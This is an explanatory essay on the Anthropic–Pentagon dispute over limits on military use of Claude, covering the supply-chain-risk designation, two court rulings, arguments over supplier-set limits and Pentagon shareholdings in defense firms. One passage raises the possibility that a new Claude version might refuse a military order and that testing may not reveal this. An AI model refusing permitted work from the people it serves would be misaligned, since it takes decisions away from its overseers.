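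Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions.

In the fall of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every limit and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth's AI strategy turned the demand into general policy. Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy gave the department 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

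The clause prevents suppliers from insisting on any limit on use beyond the law. Directive 3000.09 still binds the military, but the Pentagon can rewrite or waive it. A supplier's contract term is one of the few restraints the Pentagon cannot remove on its own, which is why the term appealed to Anthropic and annoyed Hegseth. It is unclear whether the clause covers munitions that contain recognition software or only software sold as a service.

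Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the Pentagon separate reasons for the limits on using Claude for autonomous warfare and surveillance. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given what a mistake could do. This objection could lapse as the models improve. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. Better models would strengthen that objection. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore over who would decide whether to allow these uses later.

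### The Pentagon's response

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat it as essential to national security, to make it provide Claude without the limits.

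Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. In an internal memo that the press later published, Amodei reportedly called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater."

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memorandum had called Anthropic hostile, emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here." They did not reach an agreement, and the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

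Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A company that gives up that much for a contract term probably believes in it, although Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for public relations. Few defense startups could afford the same choice, because a drone maker that lost the Pentagon's business would lose most of its market, whereas Anthropic has many commercial customers.

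### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on March 9.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Risk the law covers | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | A person may manipulate a product to deny its function |
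| Ruling | August 27, 2026: designation unlawful | September 25, 2026: designation upheld, 2 to 1 |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, although Michael's memorandum had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. A new model must replace the old one entirely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each one before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

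The appeals court read its law more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law covers manipulation of a product whatever the motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions." He reasoned that Anthropic's training shapes how each new version of Claude behaves, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. The majority found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

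Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deceptive sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaces Anthropic must accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to take it because that court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The two sides have announced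 no settlement.

### Whether a supplier may set limits

The Pentagon's side starts from accountability, since voters elect the president, who commands the military, but not Anthropic's executives. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company," according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology.

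Limits set by suppliers also create practical problems. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A crew with a minute to respond to a missile cannot make that call. If twenty suppliers each wrote their own limits, an officer planning an attack would also need a lawyer to work out which software the unit could use.

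Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, not from second-guessing how the Pentagon conducts operations. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A company has good reason to refuse to sell its product for a task it knows the product can't do reliably.

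The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Lin wrote that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor it likes, and Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business. They disagree about whether the Pentagon may also bar other contractors from using that company's products.

The supplier could also share much of what it knows with the Pentagon as warnings, which neither side should object to. The maker of version 3, which hunts for targets without a radio link, could report that the munition has never flown near civilian traffic and publish its error rate elsewhere. The commander could still ignore that warning. A contract that forbids using version 3 near towns may have the same purpose, but it restricts the commander. A software limit on where the weapon can operate, which only the company can change, is stricter than anything Anthropic had because it works whether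 or not the commander agrees. Under the appeals court's broad reading, a company that refused to remove such a limit might also count as a supply chain risk, though no court has considered that case.

At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box," and Katsas worried that it was unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The neural network in a munition is also opaque and unpredictable. If the Pentagon's tests cannot show whether a new version of Claude will refuse an order, they may not show whether a retrained recognizer has started to identify tractors as targets either. The government's argument for excluding Anthropic therefore also supports testing every startup's updates much more thoroughly.

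Employees of OpenAI and Google, filing in a personal capacity, supported Anthropic in court, as did groups of former service secretaries and retired senior officers. The concern therefore extends beyond one company, but the filings don't measure what share of engineers or officers agree, because people who file briefs have chosen to take a side.

The administration has since made refusal riskier. In his June 2026 memorandum on national security AI, Trump told agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). A startup that refuses to upgrade a system before testing the change could now lose other government agreements as well as that order.

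### When the Pentagon owns shares

The Pentagon has also begun to invest in its suppliers. In July 2025 it agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, which mines the rare earths used in motors and guidance systems. In January 2026 it agreed to put $1 billion into L3Harris's missile business.

A Pentagon stake in a drone startup would ease some of the pressure to sell early. If the Pentagon bought $200 million of new shares in the munition's maker, the money would cover 40 months of losses at $5 million a month, so a two-month test would no longer threaten the company. As a large shareholder, the Pentagon could also negotiate access to crash reports and test records, although it could already demand those as a customer.

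But the Pentagon would then be the company's customer, part-owner and safety inspector at once. If its $200 million bought 10 percent of the company, and a bad test result cut the company's value by a quarter, publishing that result would lower the value of the Pentagon's stake by $50 million. That is a trivial sum in the Pentagon's budget, but the official who chose the investment would have to explain the loss. Rival companies in a fly-off would also have reason to doubt the scores if the Pentagon owned part of one entrant.

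Owning part of a company could also let the Pentagon settle disputes over limits on use before they reach a court. With enough votes, it could help replace directors who insisted on such limits. A small stake or nonvoting shares would not give it that power, so the terms of each deal matter more than its size.

A Senate defense panel wants to restrict the Pentagon's ownership stakes in private companies, create a board to oversee them and require briefings, according to *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026). For weapons, the most useful rule would be to separate the officials who manage the shares from those who judge the tests.
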